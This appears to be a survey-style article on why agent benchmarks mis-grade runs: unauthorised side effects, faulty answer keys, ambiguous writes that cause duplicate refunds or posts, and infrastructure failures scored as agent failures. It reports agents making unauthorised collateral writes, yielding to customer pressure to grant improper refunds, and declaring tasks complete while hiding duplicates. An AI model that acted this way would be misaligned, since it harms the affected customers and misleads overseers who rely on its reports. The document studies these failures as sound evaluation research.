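| Failed a required state check | 63 |
| Caused a side effect | 84 |

The last two rows overlap. Only 88 runs failed overall, so at least 59 must have had both problems.

In one run, a student asked for help with conditional probability. The agent saved an accurate handout and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's mastery profile, even though the student had not submitted any work. The same call would have been correct if the student had submitted an attempt that wasn't already in the log, so a fixed list of forbidden tool calls can't catch the mistake.

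A check can also be too strict if it doesn't allow for automatic updates. When the agent logs a valid event, the software changes some timestamps and links in the profile, so a check that forbade every profile change would fail a correct run. Wang and colleagues solve this by taking a snapshot around every tool call and replaying the software's update rules, which separates the changes the software makes automatically from those the agent makes directly.

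The shop could treat its audit log in the same way. A program would work out which rows the agent's calls should have produced and fail the run if the log differed. This is stricter than ignoring the log, but someone has to update the program's rules whenever the shop's software changes.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with these checks, giving a reward of zero to any run with a serious violation. Failures of required state checks fell from 63 to 1, and runs with side effects fell from 84 to 18. Fully successful runs rose from 92 to 145, while the content pass rate stayed at about 94%.

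Part of this gain probably came from the agent being less likely to write in general. On explanation tasks, where the agent should leave the profile unchanged, successes rose from 13 of 30 to all 30. On diagnostic tasks, where the agent must inspect the student's history and then make selective updates, successes stayed at 12 of 30. In each of two small categories of requested updates, successes fell from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6.

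### Faulty references

A comparison with the right scope still gives the wrong verdict if the reference is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the 26 original airline tasks without known problems, describes the faults in the other 24. Some answer keys contain values of the wrong data type or the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight when the policy forbids it. Some tasks are ambiguous, and others have dates in the past that make the requested action impossible.

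An answer key that contradicts the policy wrongly fails an agent that follows the policy and can wrongly pass one that breaks it. The 13 agents on Princeton HAL's leaderboard average 44% on all 50 tasks, while the 13 on the clean version average 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed about a quarter of the faulty tasks, and they may have passed some of those by breaking the policy.

Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified reference solutions because the benchmark's paper described a manual check. They also accepted the claim that each task has a single correct final database. People filling in a checklist can't find such faults if they rely on the designers' description of their work.

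References can also go out of date. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and its checks look for particular elements on a page. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in that part of the benchmark, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

Even with a correct reference solution, a check can give the wrong verdict if the software handles the reference badly. τ-bench's scorer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database the agent left behind, resets the database, carries out the reference actions in it, and compares the new hash with the first. It then leaves the database in the reference solution's state. This doesn't affect the first verdict, which is the one the benchmark's own runner uses. But *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes evaluation software that scored each run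 again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution.

Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. The number of runs that passed the database test fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 percentage points and changed which agent scored highest.

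### How much of the gap came from grading

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed the same airline tasks by reading trajectories. They report τ-bench's reliability measure, pass^k, for five attempts and estimate it as follows:

```
pass^5 = (1/T) · Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)
```

T is the number of tasks. For task i, nᵢ is the number of runs and cᵢ is the number of successes. C(a, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of five runs that contain no failure. If an agent passes nine runs out of ten, the fraction is 126/252, or 50%. pass^5 is therefore very sensitive to a check that occasionally fails a good run.

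The review found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Across 13 models, the average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without these problems. The first figure is 48% lower than the second, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as under-eliciting the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

Grading caused only part of that gap. For the overall average to be 20.8%, the faulty tasks must have averaged 1.6%. Each faulty task therefore lowered the overall score by about 0.77 points, so counting the tasks with each kind of fault gives a good estimate of how much that fault contributed to the gap.

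| Kind of fault | Tasks | Approximate share of the 19.2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | 6.9 points |
| Type error in grading, or wrong value in the answer key | 3 | 2.3 points |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | 6.1 points |
| Inconsistent data or a broken tool | 5 | 3.8 points |

The first two rows are grading faults in the ordinary sense, and they account for about 9 of the 19 points. Type errors in grading account for only two tasks, or about 1.5 points. The ambiguous tasks are harder to classify. In one, the customer never specifies a payment method, but the answer key requires a particular one. In another, the simulated customer departs from its instructions and books a new flight, which is not the grader's fault. Counting all eight ambiguous tasks as grading faults would raise the total to about 15 points.

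These figures assume that the faulty tasks, once repaired, would be about as difficult as the sound ones. They may have been harder, because the review began with tasks that almost every agent failed. If so, some of the increase came from removing difficult tasks. But an earlier review by a team at Amazon supports the diagnosis. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of it only after finishing their own analysis.

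### What each repair can catch

Accepting several end states fixes the store-credit problem, but a full list of them quickly becomes too long. A task with ten independent choices between two acceptable options has 1,024 correct final states. A condition such as "exactly one refund, to the card or to store credit" is easier to write. A looser condition, such as "there is a card refund or a store-credit refund", would also accept an agent that issued both and paid the customer $80.

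CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, defined one of its accepted outcomes too loosely. One attack extracts information by making the database pause and measuring the delay. The check for this attack looked for a SLEEP command in the database log but didn't confirm that the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

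Another repair is to list the changes that the agent may make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks:

```
collateral damage = W ∖ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)
```

W is the set of successful writes in the trajectory, A_explicit is the set of writes the user authorised, and A_implicit is a small set of routine bookkeeping writes. For order 17, A_explicit would contain the refund and the status change, and A_implicit could contain the audit rows. Because W comes from the trajectory, this method catches an unauthorised change that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of two snapshots would miss. But the list of allowed writes specifies only which fields may change, not their new values, so detecting an incorrect refund amount, such as $400, requires a separate condition on the final state.

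Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorised write. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask a question before acting. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run meets the goal automatically and any write counts as unauthorised. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

People don't always agree on what belongs on the list. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket. Some employers would welcome the comment, but the benchmark counts it as damage. Three outside reviewers examined a sample of writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them and agreed with the benchmark on 72, but other writes remained disputed. Counting only the writes that people outside the organisation can see lowers the damage rate over all runs from 15.2%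 to 7.6%.

A scripted reference solution may not reveal that a task is faulty. If the designer writes the check separately, running the script shows that the task is solvable and that the check accepts at least one solution. But τ-bench creates its reference state by running the script, so the script matches the reference even if it cancels a flight against policy. All of τ-bench's tasks had such scripts, including the faulty ones.

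Designers also need to test the check with runs that should fail. Before its experiments, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* introduced known damage into every database system it used and confirmed that the diff detected it. For the shop, a designer could change the second customer's address by hand and confirm that the check fails, then issue store credit and confirm that it passes.

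Chen developed eight tests for scorers. For example, a run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict. To evaluate the tests, Chen planted defects in three scoring setups. The tests detected 54 of the 57 cases in which the defect demonstrably changed the scorer's behaviour. All three misses involved the same defect, in which the scorer suppresses its own errors. The detection rate could be lower for defects that were not planted.

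Reading the logs of surprising failures can reveal faults that automated tests miss, such as a conflict between the answer key and the policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. The models were useful for narrowing the search but not for deciding which tasks to remove.

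This procedure skips every run that the benchmark marked as a success, so it can find false fails but not false passes. It also doesn't distinguish among justified failures. Kirgis and colleagues examined these separately in 13 tasks where the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

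## Writes that time out and may or may not have happened

Even a check with the right scope and a correct reference depends on the state having settled by the time the program reads it. Suppose the agent calls `create_refund` for order 17 and, after 30 seconds, receives only "timeout". The refund may or may not have gone through. This is an *ambiguous write*, a state-changing call whose response does not show whether it took effect.

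In this example, `create_refund` writes a refund record and then instructs the bank to pay. The timeout fits at least four hidden outcomes.

| Hidden outcome | If the agent stops | If the agent calls again at once |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the service | customer gets $0 | customer gets $40 |
| The service issued the refund, but the reply got lost | customer gets $40 | customer gets $80 |
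| The request is still in flight and will go through later | customer gets $40 | customer gets $80 |
| The service wrote the record but failed before instructing the bank | customer gets $0, despite the record | customer gets $40, with two records |

The agent receives the same message in all of these cases, even though stopping is wrong in some and retrying is wrong in others. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls outcomes *observation-equivalent* if they produce the same response with the same probability and the agent's reads return the same results until the effect becomes visible.

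A duplicate can also arise without an error. Some networks resend a message until they receive a confirmation, so the service may execute one request twice. After such a *redelivery*, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate.

### What the final snapshot can get wrong

Suppose the original request spends 90 seconds in a queue. The agent gets the timeout at second 30, finds no refund in the database, calls `create_refund` again and finishes at second 50. A snapshot at that moment contains exactly one refund, so the run passes. Forty seconds later the original request goes through, and the customer has two refunds totaling $80. If the agent instead reports the refund as pending and doesn't retry, the run wrongly fails, because a snapshot at second 50 contains no refund and the only one arrives at second 90.

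A snapshot can also be out of date when the program takes it. Many services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and a change takes time to reach all of them. A program that reads a stale replica may miss the latest refund. It would then fail a run that made one refund and pass a run that made two. A check in a sandbox can avoid this by reading the main copy, but a check on a live service may have to rely on the same delayed reads as the agent.

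Waiting doesn't help if the agent has already reversed its mistake. Suppose it refunds order 17 twice, notices, and cancels the second refund, which deletes the record and takes back $40. The final database is the same as after a correct run, so the state diff is the same too. But the customer received $80 and then lost $40 of it. (If the service records the cancellation as a new entry, a closed-world diff will at least contain that entry.)

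An *effect ledger* preserves this history. It records every effect committed during a run, including those later undone. For the cancelled refund, it might look like this:

| Second | Effect at the service | Did the agent get a reply? | Still in place at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 refund for order 17 | no | yes |
| 35 | $40 refund for order 17 | yes | no |
| 60 | Cancellation of the second refund | yes | yes |

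Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, use such a record alongside a check of the final state. For each call, their software notes whether the service committed a change and whether the agent received confirmation. It counts duplicates with the formula:

```
dup = Σ over targets k of max(0, commits(k) − 1)
```

The two refunds for order 17 give one duplicate, even though the final database contains only one refund.

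The ledger has to come from the service, because the agent's trajectory contains only a timeout and a later success. The previous section's method of collecting successful writes from the trajectory would miss a refund that went through even though its call timed out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses one type of event to record that an effect occurred and another to record the status available to the agent's software (confirmed, failed or unknown).

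This separation exposes a mistake that the final state may not show. In one of their examples, the software cannot tell whether a payment went through and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never happened, the refund gives money away. If it did happen, the accounts balance even though the refund was a guess.

A ledger can also miss late effects if the program reads it too soon. Zhu, Chen and colleagues therefore certify completion only if the goal will still hold after each request already in the queue takes effect (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). They tested this rule on 37 simulated cases. Each of their four active recovery strategies had reached the goal by the deadline in 30 cases but could certify only 28. A snapshot of the goal alone would have passed the other two, one where the effect had occurred but the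 agent had no query that could confirm it, and one where the effect landed after the agent's authorisation had expired.

### The Limbo sandbox

Li built Limbo, a benchmark of six simulated services, to find out what prevents duplicates: the model, the software that runs it, or the tools' guarantees.

| Service | Writes | How the agent can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | publish a post | list of posts, up to three minutes behind on one platform and missing on another |
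| Billing | charge a customer, refund a charge | current list of charges |
| Tickets | create a ticket, add a comment, change the status | current list, or a search up to two minutes behind |
| Email | send a message | Sent folder, up to two minutes behind |
| Database | insert one or more rows, insert or update a row | current query |
| Deployment | release a software version | current list of releases |

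Charges and posts on one of the platforms accept an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a write so that the service executes the write at most once, even if it is sent again. For the shop, the key could be `refund-order-17`. Limbo's refund tool doesn't need a key because it rejects a second refund of the same charge. The shop's `create_refund` doesn't reject repeats, so it is closer to Limbo's charge tool without a key.

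The agent gets ordinary office tasks, such as billing two or three customers and then notifying the finance department. Each task ends with a request to do everything exactly once. The software attaches a fault to one particular write, so all models face the same fault in the same situation. There are twelve fault modes:

| What the agent receives | What happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | one of four outcomes: not executed; executed with the reply lost; executed 90 seconds after sending; executed after a delay of between 40 seconds and 2 hours |
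| Server error | either not executed or executed |
| Timeout on a batch of rows | the service inserted only the first half |
| Success | the service executed the request twice |
| Clear rejection | not executed, because of a temporary failure, a rate limit, a lasting outage or a renamed field |

The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a human operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. In its final report, the agent can list operations whose outcome it doesn't know. Before grading the run, the software lets all pending requests finish.

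Li reports two measures of success. For each required effect j, let nⱼ be the required number of copies, ℓⱼ the number in place at the end, and xⱼ the number executed during the run, including those later undone.

```
task success:          ℓⱼ ≥ nⱼ for every j, and no damage to unrelated records
exactly-once success:  task success, and xⱼ ≤ nⱼ for every j
```

For order 17, n is 1.

| What the agent does | x | ℓ | Task success | Exactly-once success |
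|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds once | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Refunds twice | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| Refunds twice and cancels one | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Task success is a looser standard than a well-written state check. An assertion in Agent-Diff that requires exactly one refund would reject a run that left two refunds in place, but it would still accept a run that cancelled one of the two, provided the cancellation left no other trace.

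Success rates depend heavily on the measure used. In Li's comparison of ways to prevent duplicates, four models achieved task success in at least 98% of the runs with faults, whichever method they used, but their exactly-once success ranged from 48% to 88%.

### Why checking first can fail and a reused key works

An agent whose refund request times out can check for the refund and resend the request only if the refund is missing. Li proves that no such strategy is safe if a request can stay in flight for an unknown length of time. For a write that doesn't accept a key, the proof compares the case where the original request never executes with the case where it executes δ seconds after the timeout. λ is the longest time a new effect can take to show up in a read.

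1. Take any strategy that always completes the task within T seconds when the original request never executes. It has to send the refund again within those T seconds, because nothing else can produce one.
2. Now suppose the original request does execute, but only after a delay δ that is longer than T + λ. During the first T seconds, the agent gets exactly the same responses and finds the same empty list of refunds.
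3. The strategy relies only on what the agent observes, so it sends the refund again here too.
4. The original request then goes through, and the customer receives two refunds.

If an agent always resends a missing refund within ten minutes, a request that stays in the queue for an hour will cause a double payment. The agent can prevent this by never resending it, but then the customer gets nothing if the original request was lost.

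If the service guarantees that no request stays in flight for longer than Δ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds before checking. An empty list then proves that the refund didn't happen. Without such a guarantee, a query can return the correct current number of refunds while the original request is still in flight and could still produce one.

An idempotency key works without a time limit. The agent sends the refund request with a key and repeats it with the same key until it gets a confirmation. The service executes at most one request with that key, even if an earlier copy is still in flight or the network delivers a copy twice. The confirmation shows that the service has executed at least one, so it has issued exactly one refund.

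For an idempotency key to prevent duplicate writes, the service must return the original result when a request is repeated, resume an interrupted batch where it stopped, and store the key long enough to cover retries. The agent must include the key in its first request, because the service can't use a key added only to the retry to match it to the original.

### What the models did

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The main results separate six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, from two weaker ones. Li reports the ninth model separately because its test runs were incomplete. The table shows how often a run contained a duplicate.

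| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, write executed and reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, write executed | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, write executed 90 seconds after sending | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Success message, write executed twice | 74% | 75% each |

The frontier models almost always checked whether a write had happened before retrying it, which prevents duplicates unless the first write is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the latest posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared as a duplicate, 90 seconds after the first attempt. A snapshot taken after the retry but before the duplicate appeared would have contained just one post.

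In 123 runs with a delayed write, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the write again, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents waited for the delay stated in the tool's description, but they counted from the error instead of from when the write would take effect, which they didn't know. For example, an email that the agent submits at second 0 might go out at second 90 and appear in the Sent folder at second 210. If the timeout arrives at second 30 and the agent waits two minutes, it searches at second 150 and finds nothing.

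When a write had taken effect despite an error, frontier models were less likely to duplicate it if they had no way to look it up. They did so in 13% of those cases, compared with 28% when they could consult an up-to-date list and 31% when the list lagged behind. Without a list, they usually asked the human operator, who knew whether the write had happened, but when they had one they trusted an empty result.

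The choice of model made almost no difference for redelivery. The agent gets no error to react to, so the result depends on whether the tool accepts a key and whether the agent sent one in advance. Delayed writes left agents a little more room for judgement. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%.

The final reports rarely revealed the duplicate. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. Not all of these reports were careless, because after a redelivery the agent had no evidence that anything had gone wrong.

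These rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because every task included a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% for delayed writes. For faults that a check could resolve, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% among the weaker models but only from 4% to 7% among the frontier models.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested software that intercepts a repeated write, waits until a set time after the original request, and then checks whether the original write has happened. The comparison covered four models and included only delayed writes.

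| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added software | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

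Waiting worked better than keys when the delay was short and the wait was longer than the delay. With longer delays, waiting an hour still left more duplicates than using keys did. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but if the delay has no limit, any fixed wait is too short for some requests.

In a broader test of the same four models, making keys available on every write cut the duplicate rate across all faults from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed writes and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. The models included a key in 98% of cases without any extra software.

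The remaining failures show why a retry has to keep the same key. When agents repeated a delayed write with its original key, none of the 432 repeats produced a duplicate. When the original request had no key, 68% of 56 repeats produced one. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. When software attached the keys automatically, exactly-once success across all faults reached 99%.

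UndoBench supports the same conclusion. When Sah and colleagues added service-side keys to all twelve of their test workflows, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%. This test used two models, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (which Li also tested), and counted only tasks that the model could solve when there was no fault.

Real tools often don't offer such guarantees. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The standard lets developers label a tool as idempotent, but only as a general hint, and it cannot fully express any of the guarantees they consider necessary to prevent duplicates and related errors.

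Duplicates can also come from client libraries, many of which automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li added this behaviour, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The library had often created the duplicate before the model received any response, so a grader that counts every duplicate refund as the agent's error would misjudge these runs.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

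Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check into a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the refund with an idempotency key.
2. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes the result to the agent.
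3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and tests the postcondition, such as "the table contains one $40 refund for order 17".
4. The test returns one of three values. On *true*, the wrapper reports success without retrying. On *false*, it sends the refund again with the same key. On *unknown*, it waits and tests again.
5. If the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports a failure.

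The value *unknown* prevents the wrapper from treating a delayed read as proof that nothing happened. But it helps only if the test returns *unknown* whenever the original request could still go through. If the test returns *false* as soon as it finds no refund, the wrapper runs into the problem from Li's proof, and only the key can prevent a duplicate. The last step also reports a failure to the agent even when the refund may have happened, so the agent can't distinguish that case from a refund that failed.

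The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks: activating a customer account and recording an invoice. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs. These are the results at the highest fault level:

| Task | Method | Successful runs | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | retry without checking | 64% | 72% |
| Activate customer | wrapper | 100% | 20% |
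| Record invoice | retry without checking | 96% | 76% |
| Record invoice | wrapper | 100% | 20% |

A task's success rate may not show how often runs create duplicates. In the invoice task without the wrapper, 24 of the 25 runs succeeded and 19 contained a duplicate, so at least 18 successful runs contained one. These runs passed because the postcondition requires a row with the right invoice number and amount but doesn't limit the number of rows.

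The comparison overstates how much the wrapper would help a careful agent, because the other agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate test suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in about 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in about 28%. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

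Li tested a similar wrapper, without automatic keys, in Limbo. It raised the exactly-once success rate of the weakest of four models from 59% to 62% but made almost no difference to the other three, which already checked before retrying. A more elaborate version added a message after ambiguous errors saying that the wrapper would verify any repeated write. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed writes rose from 50% to 71%.

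Checking is also not enough when a write has only partly happened. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Neither retrying without a check nor adding a key to each call ever led to a recovery. A method that checked first recovered in 26% of the runs, all in a cloud deployment where it could confirm that the new service existed and then redirect traffic to it. In a Git task, the interrupted command had left a lock file. The agent couldn't continue until someone removed the file, and the method had no step for removing it.

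### Testing more than one hidden outcome

If the write has always happened when the agent gets an ambiguous reply, an agent that simply assumes success will look reliable. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running each task in two hidden worlds. In twelve tasks, such as booking a train or issuing a refund, the first call to make the required change returns a status like "pending" or "processing". The reply is the same in both worlds, but the change has taken effect in only one of them. Every task includes a tool for checking whether the change took effect.

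| Situation | Tasks completed by 15 open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, change had happened | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, change had not happened | 14 of 180 |

The third row shows that the models usually failed when they needed to act again. A test with only the first two rows would suggest that ambiguous replies hardly matter.

In the logs, the ambiguous reply appeared in 310 runs. In 235 of these, the agent made neither a successful query about the affected operation nor a successful related retry, and in most of the 235 it then submitted its work as finished. The 235 runs reached the goal in 52 of 119 cases when the change had happened and in none of 116 when it hadn't. The agent hadn't checked in those 52 runs, and the final state was correct only because the change happened to have gone through.

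Zhu and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and several of the models were weak. Three completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even with normal replies. A status like "pending" may also sound more reassuring than a timeout. The results therefore don't contradict Limbo, where frontier models usually checked.

UndoBench illustrates the risk of testing only one outcome. Its main experiment runs each task with and without a fault, and in the fault runs the service always carries out the change before the reply is lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.54% of the tasks without the fault. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.72% of the tasks they could complete. When the software automatically repeated failed calls, 53.33% of the runs contained a duplicate.

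A later test included seven workflows in which a method that normally checks before retrying had no way to check. It didn't retry, and it recovered every time because the change had already happened in each case. If the original refund request for order 17 had been lost, the same rule would leave the customer without a refund.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, separate good decisions from lucky ones. The agent makes one decision after a timeout and a read that finds nothing. The software then plays out this decision in three worlds: the original request failed for good, it is still in flight, or it has taken effect but doesn't show up yet. A retry counts as justified only in two cases:

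- The agent reuses a valid key from the original request.
- The evidence rules out both an existing effect and a later one in every world that fits the agent's observations.

| Decision | Request failed for good | Still in flight | Done but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | one effect | one effect | one effect |
| Retry with a different key | one effect | two effects | two effects |
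| Leave the matter unresolved | no effect | one effect | one effect |

In one test, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and an unrelated one labelled "Candidate recovery key". In 40 decisions, the model used the right key 10 times, made an unjustified retry 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Across the three worlds, 41 of the 120 outcomes had exactly one effect and a completed recovery. A final-state check would score all 41 the same, but only 30 of them came from using the right key. The other 11 came from unjustified retries in the one world where the original request had failed, and the same retries produced 22 duplicates in the other two worlds.

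The label on the unrelated key made a large difference. When the prompt called that key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra always used the right key, so the effect may be specific to Luna.

Liu and colleagues test single decisions on four software tasks, where waiting gives the agent no new information. In one of their supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the write's outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of the delayed writes. The tasks and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that declines to retry when asked once may still retry a few steps later.

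## Infrastructure failures scored as the agent's failures

When a refund request times out, the agent gets a message and can react to it. If the systems used to run the test break, the agent may not get that chance. Testing an agent on order 17 requires a container (an isolated workspace where the agent's software runs), a connection to the language model's provider, and a program that starts and grades the run. An *infrastructure failure* is a breakdown in any of these, as opposed to a mistake by the agent.

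| What happens after the agent looks up order 17 | Refund record | Order status | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets to issue the refund | none | delivered | fail |
| The container exceeds its memory limit and the host kills it | none | delivered | fail |
| The model provider has an outage | none | delivered | fail |
| The provider rejects further requests because the account has reached its rate limit | none | delivered | fail |

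All four runs leave an empty diff, so the check gives them the same verdict. A crash between the two writes is just as hard to recognise, because it leaves a refund record and the old status, the same state that would result if the agent had forgotten to call `set_status`.

When a task requires no change, a crash can produce a false pass instead. If order 17 has already been refunded, a run that crashes before its first tool call leaves the database in the correct state, so the check passes it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, guards against this with a rule that an unscored run never counts as a refusal or as a correct decision not to act.

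### How a missing verdict becomes a zero

According to Thinking Machines' documentation page *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalError*, the company's benchmark runner catches network, timeout and sandbox errors, scores the affected example as a failure with a reward of 0, and moves on to the next one. The average score includes these zeros, but the runner keeps the error details, so an analyst can separate those examples from real failures later.

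Sometimes the grader breaks. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, uses the term "false zero" for a reward of 0 from a grader that never ran. One of its tasks relied on an LLM judge, but the sandbox didn't provide the key the judge needed to reach its model. All 189 recorded runs scored zero, even though some transcripts show that the agent had produced the requested work. *AOS-Bench* dropped the task.

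τ-bench's airline tasks had a less obvious version of this problem on Princeton's leaderboard. The grader runs only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that one agent setup, the Generalist, often finished with a closing message that the customer hadn't asked for. The customer usually didn't reply with the marker, so the software stored a zero without comparing the databases. Replaying the agent's actions through the benchmark's own reward function raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 30% to 43%. A rival setup barely moved, because the grader had already run on its episodes.

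Software can also record a missing decision as a bad one. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models run the four companies in a simulated supply chain, where each company decides how many units to order in each period. If a call to the model failed, the software entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 calls to GPT-6 Luna. After Amar separated failed calls from violations, each model committed only one real violation in the second round.

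The false zeros also distorted the study's main measurement, which was how much more the companies' orders fluctuated than customer demand. A company that appears to skip an order and then catches up adds to the fluctuation.

The two models' calls failed for different reasons. Luna's account allowed 20 requests per minute, and the failures from this limit disappeared once the software stayed within it. DeepSeek's answers had hit a cap of 4,000 output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). With the cap at 12,000, seven calls still failed because the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. The rate-limit errors were clearly infrastructure failures, but the seven empty answers look more like a failure of the model. Amar recommends distinguishing "the agent decided X" from "the agent never decided", which an evaluator can do without first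 settling whether the infrastructure or the model was at fault.

Failed calls didn't explain all the odd results, however. Amar ran Luna twice on the same three games with a supplier fire, and no call failed in either run. In one game, the fluctuation at the supplier was still 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. An earlier draft blamed Luna's first-round results on failed calls, an explanation Amar now calls incomplete.

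### The robot that reported an outage

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a case where the agent handled an infrastructure failure correctly. The agent controls a simulated robot arm and finds objects through a separate perception service. When that service went offline, the agent reported that vision was down, which was probably the best it could do. The checker examined the objects' positions, found the task undone, and marked the run as a failure.

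A larger problem in the first round of experiments was that the software counted 30 episodes as task failures when they had ended because the connection to the model was lost. This distorted the comparisons used to choose which version of the agent's instructions to keep. Since then, Yang and Xu have rerun such episodes and left the originals out of the results. They also treat every episode with a connection error in the perception service as inconclusive, whatever its outcome. Discarding only the failures would inflate the score, because successes despite an outage would still count.

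Of 12,528 recorded episodes, 12,215 were conclusive, so about 2.5% were not. Rechecking the earlier results under the perception rule changed none of them.

### What happened when Anthropic loosened the limits

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks in Anthropic's runs were failing because of container errors. A container has two resource settings, the amount the host reserves for it and the limit at which the host kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for the task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a provider that tolerates such spikes.

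Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports what happened under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. The model, the agent software and the tasks stayed the same. The report gives these figures for three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified (1×) | 5.8% | baseline |
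| Three times the specification (3×) | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1× and 3×, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 percentage points without a significant gain in score. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution when it hit the limit and lost its container.

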